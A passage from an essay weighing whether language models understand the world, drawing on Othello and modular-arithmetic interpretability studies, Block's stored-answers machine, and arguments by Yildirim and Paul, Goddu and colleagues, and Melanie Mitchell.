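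*State-of-the-world understanding* connects such concepts into facts, including facts that change. The main example is a network trained on lists of moves in Othello. Researchers removed all games with a particular opening from its training data, a quarter of all possible games, and the network still chose legal moves in those games. They could also use linear probes to recover the board from its activations once they labelled discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Changing a disc in this internal board made the network choose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

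*Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them. The best evidence for it comes from a very small transformer that learned to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. It first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it began to get nearly all the new ones right.

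Researchers worked out how. The transformer treats each number as a turn around a circle with 113 positions, and combines two turns using the rule

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

along with the matching rule for sines. It then scores every possible answer *c* to the sum of *a* and *b*:

score = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

Here *k* is how many times faster than normal the circle turns, and the transformer adds up the scores for five values of *k*. The correct answer, 13, scores 1 every time. When *k* is 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish the two answers reliably. At a higher value such as 50, 14 would score −0.94, so the total clearly favours 13. To test this explanation, the researchers disabled the parts that do this calculation and, separately, disabled everything else.

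Johnson-Laird and Ragni ask for this kind of explanation, and it would make the transformer fail their third step. A person would add 55 and 71 and subtract 113, without using cosines. Yet Beckmann and Queloz argue that the transformer meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it brings many facts under one true principle and can apply that principle to new cases. On their view, a system can have a form of understanding without reasoning as people do. But the transformer answers only one kind of question, so it doesn't have a mental model in the sense used here.

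Explanations of larger models cover only particular tasks. Researchers have worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku detects that a line of text is about to end, and have traced parts of how models compare numbers or plan a poem. Their tools are also open to dispute. They often train an extra network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate overlapping features, but some of the features it finds may be statistical artefacts.

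Another difficulty is that one network can use several mechanisms. The Othello network relied less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules suffice when few squares are left. Quanta Magazine compares researchers looking for a world model in a language model to the blind men and the elephant, because they find "a bit of snake here, a chunk of tree there" instead of the whole animal. Researchers have therefore used interpretability to answer Johnson-Laird and Ragni's question only for a few small networks and for parts of larger ones. "Equivocal" is probably still the right verdict on a large language model's answer about cold or cloudy weather.

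### A machine with every answer stored

A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is meant to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. It describes a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation:

1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies are all sensible.
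2. A person types sentence A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The person types sentence C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of its responses, including any clever puns.

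Nobody could build this machine. By Block's rough figures, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, and so 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences of 100 such sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be conceivable, because his target is the view that being intelligent just means being able to respond sensibly. This reply is fair, but it limits what the argument shows about real networks. None of them could store that many conversations, so sensible answers can still be good evidence of intelligence even if intelligence consists of something more.

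Block also considers the objection that he has merely given "intelligence" a new meaning. He describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. People who discover his method stop crediting him with the brilliance. Block concludes that the ordinary concept of intelligence already takes account of how someone produces a performance.

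Block accepts that Martians who behaved like us but processed information quite differently could still be intelligent. He thinks the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, but admits that he can't say much about what this is. His argument therefore rules out stored answers without establishing what would be enough for intelligence.

A billiards version of the machine would be a complete lookup table. It would contain no representation of mass that researchers could change, and changing one stored answer would not affect the others.

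Suppose a network has a sound internal model of billiards, and its answers depend on that model. It represents the balls, their masses and the walls, simulates how the scene unfolds, and can rerun the simulation with a ball removed. But it learned only from recordings and has never acted on anything. By Beckmann and Queloz's account, this network, unlike the machine, has connected the facts of each scene and found a principle that covers new ones. Other researchers disagree about whether that is enough for understanding.

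### Knowledge of tasks and knowledge of the world

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) credit language models with instrumental knowledge, which they define by the ability to perform tasks. A model that learns to predict text has to work out what task the text poses. For example, "TL;DR" signals that a summary comes next. Worldly knowledge also requires the system to use a model of the objects and processes that a statement is about.

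Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box all ten times. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. A system using a model of the objects would give the same answer to both questions. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 might have compared how plausible the phrases were, which works better for common phrases than for rare ones. They tested GPT-4 in 2023, so the result can't be used to judge current models.

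Yildirim and Paul think that text alone could still produce some worldly knowledge. A language model's weights can't hold all of its training text, so the model has to compress the text. One efficient way to do this is to represent the processes in the world that people were describing. They accept that expecting a model to do so involves "a leap of faith", because there are many other ways to compress the same text.

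Yildirim and Paul see the Othello network as evidence that this can happen, but with reservations. It learned from more than a million games on a board of only 64 squares, and each square had its own symbol, unlike objects in ordinary text. In an early study of colour, similarities between language models' internal representations of colours correlated at only about 0.2 with the similarities people see. Yildirim and Paul also point out that a detailed model takes a lot of computation to run, while a rough one can predict whether a liquid will flow left or right, though not its exact path. They therefore expect language models to acquire about as much worldly knowledge as is useful for their training tasks.

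It isn't entirely clear what Yildirim and Paul would conclude about the machine with stored answers. If instrumental knowledge is just the ability to perform tasks, the machine has it. But their glossary describes a system that *infers* the answer, and the machine only looks it up. It has no worldly knowledge, because it has no model to use. The billiards network uses a model, so it meets their condition for worldly knowledge of billiards. Ordinary knowledge also requires belief and justification, and it is a further question whether a network has beliefs. Yildirim and Paul deliberately avoid the word "understanding", though they raise the possibility of analysing it as worldly knowledge.

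### Whether a tool can know anything

In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) reply that language models have neither kind of knowledge. They compare a language model to a map, which doesn't know the way home, and an abacus, which isn't clever at arithmetic. In all three cases, they argue, the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use the tool.

The comparison with a map overlooks that a map needs a reader, whereas the Othello network's later layers use its internal board to choose a move. A satnav might be a better comparison, since it both stores a map and uses it to choose a route. Goddu and colleagues could accept this and still reply that only the driver has a destination, because they argue that language models have no tasks of their own and produce answers that are true or relevant only by our standards. They also object to the idea that a model could become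 the thing it models. This objection applies to treating a language model as a speaker because it imitates speakers, but not to the claim that the billiards network understands billiard balls, since understanding them doesn't require becoming one.

Their other main argument is about learning. If you see lights on a wall change repeatedly from green to yellow to red, you can predict the next colour without knowing that the light comes from a traffic signal outside, or what would change the sequence. They cite evidence that people get their concept of a cause from experience of their own and others' goal-directed actions. They conclude that no amount of prediction from observations could give a system the idea of making something happen.

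The traffic light example shows that someone can predict well without knowing the cause, but it doesn't rule out learning causes by observing, because observations can include other people's interventions. If you saw someone switch off the signal and the wall go dark, you would learn something about what produces the pattern. Goddu and colleagues' own account of human learning includes the actions of others, which children presumably watch. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's transformer learned to answer counterfactual questions just by predicting data that included the results of interventions.

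Goddu and colleagues would deny any knowledge to both the machine with stored answers and the billiards network. This is easy to defend for the machine but harder for the network, which can work out what would have happened without ball A, and that is more than predicting the next colour. If engineers attached a robot arm, the network might play a good shot at its first attempt, using the model it already had. If acting is what matters, it would have gained an understanding of billiards with that shot, although its model had not changed. Goddu and colleagues could avoid this conclusion by saying that one shot isn't enough and that understanding requires the needs and purposes of a living, social being, but then the network's lack of practice at billiards isn't the real obstacle.

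### Maps, orreries and simulators

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell grants that "understanding" is ill-defined. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), she argues that one key to human understanding is having compressed causal models of how parts of the world work, which people can run to make predictions. She contrasts this with a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions. It tended to label a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions than benign ones in its training data.

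Mitchell uses a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can help to answer. For the solar system, it looks like this:

| Model | What it can answer | What it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | The stored questions | Anything else |
| Map | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Where will Earth and Mercury be tomorrow? |
| Orrery (a mechanical model with moving planets) | Where will Earth and Mercury be tomorrow? | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were heavier? |
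| Simulator with gravity | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were heavier? | Whatever depends on details it leaves out |

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained two transformers to predict orbits, and the two would fall at different points on this scale. The one that fitted an ellipse to 100 past positions resembles an orrery, while the one that represented the force is closer to a simulator.

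Mitchell matches two kinds of evidence about language models to the middle rows. The distances between words give the models something like a map, and their ability to track who is doing what in a story may reflect something like an orrery. She knew of little evidence that they could run detailed causal simulations. She concludes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, also from 2025, that claims of abstract world models in language models are "not yet supported by strong evidence", and that some networks' abilities seem to come from large collections of heuristics.

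Block's machine is at the weakest end of the scale, and Mitchell doubts that stored answers should count as a model at all. The billiards network, at the strongest end, has what she considers key to understanding, though she doesn't claim that a simulator is sufficient. She adds that a model is useful only to a user with the perception and intelligence to use it, and that nobody knows what that user is inside a brain or a machine. In the billiards network, it would be whatever part chooses to remove ball A and interprets the result. If that part handled only the kinds of question in its training, the network could have an excellent simulator and still use it poorly.

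### What evidence could settle

According to Mitchell, researchers in language processing split almost evenly in a 2022 survey on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". They may have disagreed about what future models will be able to do, or about what "understand" means. More evidence would help settle only the first disagreement.

Mitchell's disagreement with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is mostly factual. Sutskever holds that a large network learns a compressed, usable representation of the world by predicting text. He and Mitchell have a similar idea of what such a representation would be, so probes, interventions and questions about unfamiliar situations could show who is right about a given network. The answer may well be different for billiards and for social life. Whether a network reasons as people do is also a factual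 question, but answering it requires knowing how people reason, which psychologists still disagree about.

An experiment could also test Goddu and colleagues' claim about learning. One network would push billiard balls and see what happened. A second would see recordings of the same pushes and results, and a third would see only balls rolling undisturbed. All three would then predict the effects of new kinds of push. If the second did as well as the first, acting would not be necessary for learning what makes a difference to the outcome. If it did much worse despite having the same information, that would support the claim.

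But suppose they responded to a success by saying that the second network still didn't grasp what it is to *make* something happen. The disagreement would then be about whether understanding requires purposes of one's own, rather than about any answer the network could give. Neither the gate task nor a complete account of the network's weights could settle that. Evidence could still show whether a system has goals, once people agree on what having a goal involves.

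Block considers the possibility that "intelligence" refers to whatever kind of processing people turn out to use. If people turned out to look up stored answers, as his machine does, he would then have to call the machine intelligent, though he thinks psychology has all but ruled this out. People may well understand billiards through a mixture of rough simulation, remembered cases and simple rules. If so, finding the same mixture in a network would not be a reason to deny that the network understands billiards.
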